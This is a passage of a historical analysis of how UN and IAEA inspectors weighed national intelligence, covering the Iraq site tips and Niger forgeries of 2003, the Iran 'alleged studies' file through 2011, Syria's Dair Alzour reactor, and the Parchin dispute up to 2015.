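Blix estimated that governments suggested about 100 sites to UNMOVIC. Inspectors had time to visit about 30 of them before leaving Iraq on 18 March 2003, and found no weapons of mass destruction at the sites they visited.

The British figures are more detailed but do not agree. Britain gave the inspectors intelligence on 19 sites. According to an official British review cited by the Iraq Inquiry, UNMOVIC visited seven of them, examined part of another and searched one more with ground-penetrating radar. Tim Dowse, a British official, told the Inquiry that inspectors had visited ten and got results at four. Two of these results were illegal imports unconnected with weapons of mass destruction. The other two were illegally imported engines for the Al Samoud 2 missile and a collection of old nuclear documents in a scientist's house.

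Inspectors found the documents on 16 January 2003. Iraq should have declared them, but Blix said they revealed nothing new. On the same day, inspectors found empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons at the Ukhaider ammunition depot. Blix said they found these without a tip, at a site Iraq had declared. The most important discovery came mainly from measurement. Experts concluded that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC had time to destroy about 70 of them.

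According to the Iraq Inquiry, the office of Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the prime minister's staff on 12 February that British intelligence was responsible for two of the three finds UNMOVIC had made in more than 550 inspections. A visit based on a British tip was therefore much more likely to turn something up than an ordinary one, although many ordinary visits were meant only to familiarise inspectors with the sites. Blix objected that the tips' success depended on what counted as a hit, since the governments had said that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction and their tips had led to some engines and old papers.

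The United States did not give inspectors all of its intelligence on suspected weapons sites. On 6 March 2003, CIA director George Tenet wrote that his agency had given them detailed information on every site of high or moderate value. In January 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not shared 21 of its 105 high- and medium-priority sites, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2004). The omission probably did not cause inspectors to miss any weapons, since the Americans found no stockpiles after the invasion either. But in the weeks before the war, it made the search look more complete than it was.

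### Why the empty sites changed few minds

Blix thought the empty sites should have led London and Washington to conclude that their sources were poor. He told the inquiry that defectors often want a reward and tend to say what they think their interrogators want to hear. If they had repeatedly been wrong about where the weapons were, there was less reason to believe their claims that the weapons existed.

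British intelligence drew a different conclusion. The note from Dearlove's office conceded that the success rate was low, but said that Iraq had often hidden something else at these places and that "Our inspections have revealed the Iraqi game." It recommended continuing inspections until one led to a find or a firm refusal of entry. The same day, British defence intelligence reported that Iraq was keeping banned material in any one place for no more than 24 hours and had crowds ready to disrupt a promising inspection. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* also quotes defence intelligence's view that mistakes had caused at least two inspections to miss concealed material.

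None of this was absurd, and UNSCOM had suspected much the same in the 1990s. But anyone who assumes that weapons are always on the move can explain away every empty building. Under the plan from Dearlove's office, either a find or a refusal of entry would confirm that Iraq was hiding weapons, while a visit that met with full cooperation and found nothing would barely count against that conclusion. If Iraq was moving everything within a day, a tip about a fixed site was of little use, and the suppliers could have said so before the inspectors went.

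About 30 visits could not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons, and Blix did not claim that they did. In 2002 he had privately believed that Iraq probably still had some. When inspectors found the chemical warheads, he wondered whether they were part of a larger hidden stock, and only later decided that they were remnants of one broken up long before. On 20 February 2003 he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he still thought there were banned items in Iraq but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. That was reasonable given the evidence he had. The British notes show much less sign of anyone losing confidence as the visits failed to find weapons.

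### The Niger papers reach the inspectors

The uranium claim began with a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The CIA circulated the report in October 2001. Four months later, CIA analysts warned that the information came from that service alone and lacked crucial details. This chronology comes from an April 2003 CIA paper that accompanies the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*.

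The claim spread anyway. On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. A week later a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies mentioned a reported deal for up to 500 tons of yellowcake, which is concentrated uranium ore. The agencies wrote in the assessment that they could not confirm the reports, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called the African claims "highly dubious", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

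The story was odd but not impossible. Blix was suspicious because yellowcake is many steps away from a bomb. Iraq also already had about 550 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected every year. The American assessment nonetheless stated that acquiring uranium ore or yellowcake would shorten the time Iraq needed to produce nuclear weapons.

In October 2002 a journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers that supposedly recorded the deal. Her source was an Italian man who wanted 15,000 euros for them. The embassy sent the papers to the State Department. Intelligence analysts there doubted the deal and offered copies to the CIA, which did not press for them. In January 2003 the same analysts warned that the papers might be forgeries, and a CIA officer only then discovered that the agency had no copy. The Senate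 Intelligence Committee later criticised the CIA for taking months to examine the papers, as Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence* reported.

The IAEA had to wait as well. Jacques Baute, the French scientist who led its work on Iraq, asked the United States on 6 January 2003 for whatever it could provide about the deal. The papers arrived on 4 February, a week after President George W. Bush had cited the British claim in his State of the Union address. Baute recalled that getting them took a few months, which fits the dates if he was counting from the British dossier.

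The inspectors may have received the original-language papers by accident. The CIA's instructions allowed the information to go to the IAEA, and officials took this as permission to hand over the documents themselves. The Office of the Vice President found this odd. The CIA's own analysts were working from an English translation, which reached them only on 7 February and left out the originals' errors of format and grammar. With only a summary or a translation, the IAEA would have had much less chance of recognising the forgery.

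American officials also briefed the IAEA on 4 and 5 February. They said two streams of reporting suggested Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some details. Bush had not told the American public about these doubts.

### How the IAEA exposed the forgery

Baute was travelling constantly with ElBaradei when the papers arrived. In conversations recorded by PNNL, he says it was obvious the papers were wrong once he could sit down with them for a couple of hours. According to a journalist's account in Prothom Alo, he needed only a few Google searches.

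The mistakes were crude. One letter supposedly came from Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, but sources told CNN (2003) that the signature was "childlike" and clearly not his. Another, dated October 2000, was on the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s and carried the signature of a man who had stopped being foreign minister 14 years earlier. The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*, apparently describing the same letter, put the gap at 11 years. Either way, anyone with a list of Niger's past ministers could have noticed the error.

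Besides finding these mistakes, the IAEA questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal. Iraq described an official's visit to several African countries in February 1999 that might have started the story. The agency also obtained genuine letters from the government of Niger and compared their form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed with the result. On 3 March, about four weeks after receiving the papers, the IAEA gave the United States its analysis. It had spotted the forgery in hours, but took longer to reach a conclusion it could defend before the Security Council.

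On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He promised to follow up any further evidence. Blix thought it might have been better to call the documents fake. On 11 March the CIA wrote that it did not dispute the IAEA's finding.

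ElBaradei also said there was no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. This broader claim was harder to establish, because a forged contract does not prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium. The British government maintained that it had intelligence from several other sources about the 1999 visit, and that it had not had the forged papers when it made its assessment. Britain had cited this evidence without sharing it, the CIA's paper notes, so the IAEA could not judge it. British ministers later said they had passed inspectors all relevant "UK-owned" intelligence, a phrase that would exclude anything another country's service had given them under originator control.

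France had seemed to support the claim independently. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and indicated that French officials believed it. Baute later told the Americans that this French assessment rested on the same documents the United States had given the IAEA, and that the French seemed embarrassed after looking at them again. Two informants had also told American naval investigators that uranium for Iraq was in barrels at the port of Cotonou in Benin, but an American official who looked in the warehouses in February 2003 found cotton.

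Baute attributed the IAEA's success to a "coherent picture" of Iraq's nuclear programme. The agency's staff knew the programme so well that they could tell whether a new report repeated, fitted or contradicted what they already knew. A contradiction was worth investigating, but analysts also had to ask each time what might be wrong with the report. He suspected that national agencies had missed the forgery because their analysts were shaping their work to please their superiors, who wanted proof of a revived nuclear programme. This may be part of the explanation, but the CIA's own chronology also describes simple neglect, since the CIA went three months without obtaining papers that the State Department had offered it.

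The IAEA came out of the affair well, but a colleague who interviewed Baute said the Niger papers had revived member states' unease about its use of intelligence, which the agency had finally overcome in the early 1990s. She thought the case should have reassured them, because it showed that the agency did not accept intelligence at face value. But it also showed that major governments would pass on forged documents, and Iran would soon claim that the evidence against it was forged too.

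### The laboratories nobody could test

The United States and Britain also claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. This was harder to check than the Niger story because there was no letter to compare with a genuine one and no fixed site to visit. Blix discussed checkpoints and helicopter patrols with the Iraqis, who cooperated. Amir al-Saadi, the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors, told him that the idea of such laboratories on Iraq's roads scared him. But even if the patrols had stopped hundreds of ordinary lorries, that would not have ruled out laboratories elsewhere.

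The best way to test the claim would have been to question the people who made it. The most important was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined his reporting. German intelligence would not let the CIA interview him before the war, so the inspectors had no chance of interviewing him either. Blix said that UNMOVIC very rarely had contact with any source. He saw this as an advantage, because informants could not mislead inspectors who relied on photographs and their own interviews. But it also meant that the inspectors could not expose an informant who was lying.

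Blix partly addressed this problem by limiting what he told the Council. An Australian inspector, Rod Barton, had shown him evidence that Iraq might still have anthrax, and he found it convincing. But part of it rested on a CIA document that the Americans would not let him see, so he would not assert that the anthrax existed and said only that weapons might exist.

This restraint kept UNMOVIC from endorsing a false claim, but UNMOVIC still could not show that the claim was false. In March 2003 a British draft resolution included surrendering the mobile laboratories among six tests of Iraqi cooperation, which Iraq could not do because it had no such laboratories. After the invasion American forces seized trucks that briefly seemed to confirm the claim, but the trucks were not weapons laboratories. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had made the story up.

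## The intelligence file on Iran, 2004–2011

In July 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq, American officials showed the IAEA a new intelligence file in Vienna. It described Iranian work on a nuclear warhead for a missile, most of it from 2002 and 2003. The agency called the contents the "alleged studies" and spent the next six years trying to decide how far to rely on them. In November 2011 it told the Board of Governors that the information from the file and other sources was "overall, credible".

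Iran was already under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the file. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear construction at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had experimented for years with undeclared nuclear material, and Iran admitted that a clandestine supply network had given it designs for enrichment centrifuges. This evidence, which came from inspections and Iran itself, proved that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA, but not that the work was meant for a weapon.

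### The documents and their origin

The file contained letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, and ran to more than a thousand pages, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011). Its three subjects included high explosives and the conversion of uranium into uranium tetrafluoride, or "green salt", a step toward making the gas that centrifuges enrich. In an implosion bomb, explosives around the core must go off almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly, and the papers described detonators fast enough to make this possible.

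Much of the rest concerned the re-entry vehicle of Iran's Shahab 3 missile, the nose section that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Engineers had modelled at least 14 successive designs for fitting a new, round payload into it. They had also worked on a firing system that would set the payload off in the air or on impact. The documents named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of the research.

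Accounts of where the file came from kept changing. Journalists and IAEA officials first heard that someone had stolen a laptop from a participant in the programme whom German intelligence was trying to recruit. Intelligence officials gave a different account to Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, which published it in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). They said that an Iranian working for the Germans had given electronic files to his wife shortly before his arrest, and that she had fled to Turkey and handed them to American officials. "Laptop" might refer only to how the United States passed the data on.

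Gareth Porter, an American investigative journalist who believes the file is a forgery, accepts neither story. He cites a German foreign ministry official who said, soon after the file's existence became public, that an Iranian dissident group had supplied it. Porter suspects the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an armed opposition group, and thinks Israel was behind the file. He also points out that in one published account Iran discovered the spy in 2003, although four of the missile documents describe work finished in early 2004.

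Because the stories about where the documents came from were inconsistent, nobody outside the intelligence agencies could tell who had handled them. The IAEA therefore had to judge the file mainly by its contents and by what it could find elsewhere. The inconsistencies do not prove forgery, because an agency may put out a false story to protect a real source.

### The 2007 work plan

Iran at first refused to discuss the file in any detail. In February 2006 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been observing voluntarily since late 2003, so inspectors lost some of their ability to check the claims themselves.

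ElBaradei tried to break the deadlock with a "work plan", which IAEA and Iranian officials agreed in Tehran on 21 August 2007. The text is attached to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007). The plan listed the open questions about Iran's past nuclear work, such as its plutonium experiments and its uranium mine at Gchine, and set an order for settling them. The IAEA confirmed that it had no other questions about the past. Once Iran had carried out the plan, safeguards there would become routine.

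The plan dealt with the alleged studies separately. Iran called them politically motivated and baseless, but agreed to assess the documents "as a sign of good will". The IAEA promised to give Iran "access to the documentation it has in its possession", and Iran would respond "upon receiving all related documents". Access could mean only viewing a page on a screen, while receiving a document normally means keeping it. The wording obscured this difference. The IAEA could not resolve it alone because the supplying states retained originator control over the documents.

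Albright and Shire (2007), in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues*, urged the Board to ask both sides what the agreement meant. Western governments objected on more political grounds. Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA until 2006, recalls in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that the United States, Britain, France and Israel were furious because ElBaradei was close to clearing the questions that justified pressure on Iran. By February 2008 the agency had settled or closed the six other questions, which left the alleged studies as the main dispute.

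### Papers Iran could see but not keep

Between February and May 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of the documents. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, described the meetings to the Board in a speech that appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). He said that Iranian experts had seen 86 pages in a slide presentation and had spent three days taking notes. The IAEA gave them a list of the documents but no copies, because the United States had not given permission. Soltanieh asked whether a government that makes an accusation may also tell the agency how to use the evidence.

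It is unclear how much of the file Iran saw. Soltanieh said the IAEA had told him it had shown Iran everything related to the alleged studies, but 86 pages is a small part of the thousand or more the agency later counted. Some of the difference may come from later deliveries, since Soltanieh complained that the United States had produced new documents during the process. Jenkins writes that Iran never saw the material in full.

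ElBaradei agreed with part of the complaint. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008), he told the governors on 2 June that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and "was unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran". He asked for the release of documents that would not help anyone build a bomb, especially those that supposedly linked the three subjects. In later statements he called on the supplying states to let the agency share what they had given it.

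The suppliers had reasons to refuse to let Iran have copies. Some pages might have contained useful information about weapons. A copy can also reveal a source, because governments sometimes vary the punctuation or wording of each copy of a secret document to trace leaks. Albright's group heard that Iran had already arrested the source. Protecting him would matter less if that was true, but other people might still have been at risk, and the suppliers could hardly explain this to Iran.

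The ban damaged the inquiry. With copies, Iran could have checked the letters against its own files and pointed to specific errors, or would have found it harder to dismiss them in general terms. The IAEA would have learned something either way. Without them, Iran could say that it had never had a proper chance to answer, and other governments found this persuasive. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia criticised the suppliers for withholding the papers, according to a leaked American cable on WikiLeaks (2009). Iran also complained, in a letter that the IAEA circulated, that the agency's technical briefing to member states on 1 September 2009 was one-sided and had poisoned the atmosphere.

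The ban on copies kept Iran from rebutting particular pages, but Iran had other ways to answer. In May 2008 it submitted a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but dwelt on the documents' form and format. It did not let inspectors into workshops where, according to the documents, engineers had made parts for the missile, and it did not explain why it needed its fast detonators. From August 2008 it stopped discussing the subject substantively.

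Two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, thought the problem began earlier, with how intelligence entered the agency. In a passage that Jenkins quotes, they write that a government usually gave it to an assistant in the director general's office or to the head of safeguards, or held a closed briefing in its own embassy. The IAEA had no established process for telling the accused state or the Board. Rauf and Kelley wanted the accuser to present its evidence to the Board and the accused to reply. This would be fairer, but a supplier that had refused to let Iran keep 86 pages would probably have shared much less under that process.

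### How the IAEA tested the file

The IAEA first met several times with officials of the state that had supplied the documents and asked what forensic tests they had done and who their underlying sources were. These were sensible questions, but the answers could not corroborate the file because they came from the same government.

The agency then compared the file with information from other governments. In February 2008 Olli Heinonen, the head of the safeguards department, told diplomats that intelligence agencies of several countries had supplied corroborating evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) attached an "echo chamber warning" to this news. By 2011 more than ten other governments had contributed travel and financial records, health and safety papers, and documents on making explosive components.

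The warning was justified, because allied agencies may all be repeating one informant. For example, Global Issues' *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel* (2009) cites an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who said that the warhead designs were identical to ones his agency had obtained from other sources in Iran. The match could mean that two sets of spies had found the same genuine programme, but Porter thinks it suggests that both sets of designs came from Israel. An outsider cannot tell which is right, and the IAEA could tell only if both suppliers revealed their sources. Travel and bank records are better evidence, because they can come from airlines and banks with no connection to the original informant.

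Iran's statements gave the IAEA some of its best independent evidence. In 2008 Iran said that it had developed the type of detonator described in the file, for civil and conventional military purposes, and had fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. It also gave the agency a paper on them that two Iranian researchers had presented in 2005. The IAEA accepted that such detonators have a few non-nuclear uses, so the admission supported the file by confirming that Iran had the technology, but did not prove that it was for a bomb.

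Inspectors had also examined a 15-page document in Iran that described how to cast uranium metal into hemispheres, the shape of the parts in a bomb's core. Iran said that the supply network had included it, unrequested, with centrifuge designs. Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical document. Nobody could dismiss this one as an American or Israeli forgery, because Iran itself had it. The document showed that Iran had some knowledge relevant to weapons, but not that anyone there had used that knowledge.

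Procurement records and published research were also independent but ambiguous evidence. The agency uncovered some attempts by people linked to the programme to buy high-speed switches, fast cameras and neutron sources, and governments told it about others. Its researchers found Iranian scientific papers on how neutrons and explosions behave. All of this would be useful for designing a bomb, but also for reactor research or ordinary munitions.

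Interviews gave the agency evidence beyond the original file. In 2007 a member of the supply network told it that Iran had received information on the design of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA also met a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and confirmed his stay in three separate ways. According to one government, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. His official task in Iran was to help make tiny diamonds with explosives. The interview therefore established where he had been and what he knew, but not what he had taught there.

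The IAEA asked experts from states that had not supplied the information whether the missile work made technical sense. They compared the drawings with possible payloads, including chemical weapons and a satellite, and concluded that only a nuclear payload fitted all the features they examined, such as the size, the multiple detonators and the height of the explosion. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. This settled what the papers meant, but it did not show that Iranian engineers had written them, because a competent forger would also have designed a plausible warhead.

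The agency had less success with its own inspections. After a government reported explosive tests at the Parchin military complex, inspectors visited it twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. Common Dreams (2012) reports that Iran limited them to one area per visit but let them choose five buildings there. Later information suggested that a different building held a large steel chamber for explosive tests. Commercial satellite images were consistent with this. The IAEA also found independent evidence of the chamber's construction date and size, including a publication by the foreign expert. But by November 2011 its inspectors had not entered the building, so they had no samples to show what, if anything, Iran had tested there.

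In its report that month, the IAEA described a structured programme, the AMAD Plan, that senior officials had abruptly halted in late 2003. It said that some activities had continued after that and might still be going on, but admitted that it knew less about the later years. Much of the evidence about those years came from one or two governments, including the evidence for computer models of a bomb's core that Iran had allegedly run in 2008 and 2009. The claim that mattered most to governments in 2011, that Iran might still be working on a weapon, was therefore the least corroborated.

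Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, approved a firmer judgment than ElBaradei had ever given. ElBaradei had told the Board that the documents' authenticity was among the most difficult and important questions, and Albright said in 2008 that ElBaradei's office considered them forgeries. The change of director only partly explains the firmer judgment, because some of the agency's specialists had reached much of the 2011 conclusion while ElBaradei was still in charge. IAEA experts had already judged the new payload "quite likely to be nuclear" in a 67-page working paper, excerpts of which Albright's group published in October 2009. The same experts doubted that Iran could yet fit a reliable nuclear warhead to the missile.

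### The case for forgery

Iran's case against the documents rested mainly on how they looked. Soltanieh told the Board that none of them had a classification mark, that the letters did not follow the defence ministry's format, and that only the Persian words linked them to Iran. Porter made a longer case from published reports and interviews, including one with Heinonen, and concluded that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic".

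The absence of stamps and secrecy markings is weak evidence that the documents were forged. A senior IAEA official told Porter that it was not a "killer argument", because a supplier might have removed the markings to hide which copy it had. Heinonen said that a document taken straight from the typist's computer would not have any. When Porter asked whether the agency had requested the originals, Heinonen declined to answer. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) confirms that governments degrade sensitive evidence before sharing it, which makes it harder to authenticate. Inspectors had been able to compare the signatures and letterheads on the Niger papers with genuine ones, but the IAEA could not use the appearance of the Iran documents to rule out forgery.

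Porter's best technical argument is about the missile's nose. The drawings showed the Shahab 3 with its original cone-shaped nose. In August 2004 Iran tested a missile with a new nose, shaped like a baby's bottle, which engineers must have been developing for at least two years. Porter asks why a secret team would start designing a warhead in 2003 for a nose that the military was already replacing. A foreign forger, though, could not have known about the new design before the test.

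Heinonen suggested that Fakhrizadeh's group worked separately from the missile programme, or had received its orders before the change. Porter replies that the group was not isolated, because the file includes a letter from Fakhrizadeh asking a missile manufacturer for data. But the letter does not show that the manufacturer revealed its plans. Iran declared the Shahab 3 operational in July 2003, which Porter uses to explain how a forger might have picked the wrong missile. The declaration would also have given real engineers a reason to work on that missile. The old nose is odd and gives the forgery theory some support, but less than Porter claims.

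The green salt papers have more problems. Iranian officials spotted technical mistakes in the flow sheet, and Heinonen conceded that it contained "technical inconsistencies". The flow sheet carried the name of Kimia Maadan, a company with no known experience of conversion. Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation had set it up in 2000 to process uranium ore. Porter also asks why the military would design a conversion process when the civilian organisation was already building a plant at Isfahan.

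The IAEA's account of the project offers an answer to that last question. The agency thought the green salt was meant for a secret enrichment programme, which could not easily have used uranium from Isfahan because inspectors were measuring it. The choice of company is harder to explain. Heinonen told Porter that Kimia Maadan had worked on other contracts not mentioned in the agency's reports. In 2011 the IAEA added that, according to several governments, the company did civilian work but was also a cover for the military programme. Outsiders could not check either statement.

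Porter's more specific argument is that a forger took a project number in the file from an earlier civilian project. The file attributes the ore-processing work to "Project 5", part of a military programme that an IAEA working paper dates from early 2002. But records that Iran gave the agency show that the civilian organisation decided to build the ore plant, as "project 5/15", on 25 August 1999. The IAEA found these records consistent with its other information. The military programme may instead have taken over an existing project along with its number. The IAEA also reported in 2011 that governments dated the programme's organisation to the late 1990s or early 2000s, which makes the difference in dates weaker evidence of forgery.

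The dispute over a letter to Kimia Maadan shows that comparing copies could reveal a difference but not explain it. An engineering firm had written to the company in May 2003 about an order for industrial control equipment. The copy in the American file had handwritten notes that mentioned the leaders of the missile project. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) reports that Iran confirmed the letter was real and produced its own copy, which had no notes. Porter thinks a forger added the notes to a genuine letter to make the rest of the file look authentic. But an official could have written on one copy and filed another. Examiners would have needed the annotated original and handwriting samples to decide between these explanations.

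Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) raises a subtler objection about the foreign explosives expert. It identifies him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian specialist in making diamonds with explosives, and denies that he was a nuclear weapons expert. In 1992 he had co-written a paper, available online, on measuring explosions with optical fibres. One of the intelligence reports on Iran described a test that used this method, and the IAEA treated the match as support for the report. But a forger could have read the same paper and built the report around it, although the argument offers no direct evidence that anyone did. Published sources can corroborate a claim only if its author is unlikely to have used them.

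Albright's group and the IAEA replied mainly by pointing to the file's size and detail. An intelligence official told the group that the files held so much experimental data that faking it would be extremely difficult. The IAEA added that the reports of six engineering groups were consistent with one another and with other evidence, and that the file as a whole was too comprehensive and complex to be a likely forgery. This is a strong argument that the file was not entirely invented, but a much weaker one that nobody added a few incriminating pages to a large collection of genuine ones. A forger would have had most reason to add the pages that linked the three subjects.

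Porter's case has the same limit, because a forged note or a botched flow sheet would not make a thousand pages of missile engineering false. The IAEA was more careful than much of the public argument, which treated the file as entirely genuine or entirely fake. The agency called the information credible overall, and Porter reports that Heinonen never publicly claimed the documents were genuine. Jenkins, who shared some of Porter's suspicions, acknowledged that there was no proof of fabrication. The IAEA did not make its final assessment until 2015, and Israel did not seize Iran's nuclear archive until 2018. On the evidence available in 2011, it was reasonable to think that Iran had done some work on a weapon before 2004 while doubting particular documents in the file.

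### Syria: intelligence that came too late

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA did not receive intelligence that the building had been a nuclear reactor until after the attack, so its inspectors could not ask to visit while it was standing. The governments that knew about the building had decided not to rely on inspection. They may have feared that Syria would delay the inspectors or strip the building, but by not telling the agency they deprived it of its best evidence.

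The IAEA later found uranium particles in samples, so it could question Syria using its own evidence as well as photographs from other governments. Two years after the bombing, it was still asking about pumping equipment at the site and large purchases of graphite and barium sulphate (IAEA, 2009). Graphite slows neutrons in some reactors, which keeps the chain reaction going, and barium sulphate can serve as shielding. Syria said the purchases were for civilian purposes.

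The IAEA received the file on Iran while it could still question the people and visit the places named in it. But most of the work the file described was drawing, calculation and tests with ordinary explosives, which need not leave any uranium behind. In 2008 the IAEA said it had found no sign that Iran had used nuclear material in the alleged studies. Inspectors therefore had little to sample, and the dispute continued to depend on documents that Iran could not examine.

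## Contesting and closing the Iran file, 2011–2015

The IAEA's report of November 2011 divided the governments that had to act on it. The Board of Governors passed a resolution that month calling it essential for Iran and the agency to intensify their talks. Russia objected that Amano had relied partly on intelligence from member states. According to Hibbs, Russia also disliked how the IAEA had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist's work in Iran. The United States had already surprised Russia in 2009 by revealing intelligence about a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordo.

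Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing on how to settle the open questions, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). Under a new agreement reached in November 2013, Iran accepted 18 steps. Fifteen dealt with its declared nuclear programme, and Iran completed them all by the end of 2014. The other three dealt with "possible military dimensions", the IAEA's term for the questions about weapons work, and Iran had completed one of them by July 2015.

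### The building at Parchin

The longest argument was about one building at the Parchin military complex near Tehran. Governments had given the IAEA satellite images and other information indicating that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 and then built a building around it. By this account, the cylinder could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, and Iran used the building until late 2003. Such a chamber would suit hydrodynamic experiments, in which engineers fire explosives around a mock bomb core and measure how evenly the shock compresses it. Danilenko, whose publications described a similar chamber, denied helping to build one in Iran, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011).

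The IAEA asked to see the building at Parchin in February 2012, and Iran did not let it in until September 2015. The agency had no easy way to insist. In 1993 its Board had declared access to two North Korean sites essential and urgent, and then treated North Korea's refusal as non-compliance. *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, argued against trying this with Iran. Under the safeguards agreement the Board can only "call upon" a state to open a site, and the post argued that this is not a binding order. It also argued that Parchin was outside the IAEA's remit, because the allegations concerned explosives and not nuclear material.

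The second argument relies on the view that the IAEA may verify only the material a state declares. The Board had rejected that view repeatedly since 1992, as the IAEA (2011) pointed out. But Parchin was a harder case than North Korea, because the agency had no measurement of its own pointing to the site. In September 2012 the Board called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", the phrase it had used in 1993. But it linked that cooperation to restoring confidence in Iran's programme, and no special inspection followed.

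Meanwhile Iran was altering the site. In March 2012 unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press (AP) that satellite photographs appeared to show trucks and earth-moving vehicles there, and that Iran might be erasing evidence. Common Dreams questioned the story because the AP reporter had seen no photographs, a third diplomat could not confirm it, and an image analyst at Albright's institute said that nobody could tell a clean-up from ordinary work in a single picture.

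Commercial images that the IAEA acquired over the next few years suggested that Iran had covered the main building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls, and replaced part of the roof. They also showed that large amounts of liquid had run out of the building, and that Iran had demolished five other buildings or structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area.

Robert Kelley, the former IAEA official, thought there had never been a chamber to remove. *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* (Kelley 2015) estimated that the steel cylinder would have been 19 metres long and weighed about 200 tonnes, with another 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around it. To remove it, workers would have had to break up the concrete, cut through the steel and truck everything away. No government reported seeing this, although foreign satellites could photograph the building several times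 a day.

Kelley also doubted that Iran could have installed the vessel in 2000. Danilenko had said he was still designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, though he had not linked it to Iran. Iran had offered several times to take inspectors to Marivan, another site where governments said Iran had tested explosives, but the IAEA had declined. Kelley took this as a sign that the agency had little confidence in its information.

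Kelley's estimate makes it unlikely that Iran removed a chamber after February 2012, when the IAEA was watching, but it is less helpful for the years before. If Iran stopped using the building in late 2003, it had eight years to remove the chamber before the IAEA asked to visit, and the inspectors who came to Parchin in 2005 went to other buildings. His explanation for the later construction work, that Iran was testing how well the IAEA could analyse intelligence, is a guess. If nothing illicit had happened in the building, Iran could have shown this by opening it in 2012, though it may have had other military reasons to keep foreigners out.

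On 20 September 2015 Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building. They saw no chamber or equipment for one, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. The arrangement with Iran also provided for environmental samples. The IAEA wrote that it had ensured the samples came from the right place and had kept track of them afterwards, but did not say who had collected them.

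Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained none of the explosives or ingredients for them that would have indicated long-term storage. They did contain two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but the IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. In October Iran produced an aerial photograph to contest the satellite evidence. The agency then obtained new images from several sources, at least one of them commercial. These images supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object was at the site in the summer of 2000.

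The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. It did not conclude that Iran had tested anything at Parchin. That work also makes the sampling results harder to interpret, because it could have removed traces of stored chemicals as well as traces of a chamber. The images from 2000 are stronger evidence against Kelley's argument, which he made before the agency announced them, but they show only that a large cylinder was probably there, not what Iran used it for.

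### The leaked graph

In November 2012, while Iran was keeping inspectors out of Parchin, officials from an unnamed country critical of Iran's nuclear programme gave the press a diagram from the disputed evidence. They wanted to strengthen the case for stopping the programme. The diagram supposedly showed a yield of 50 kilotons, and the Associated Press (2012) reported that Iranian scientists had simulated a bomb more than three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

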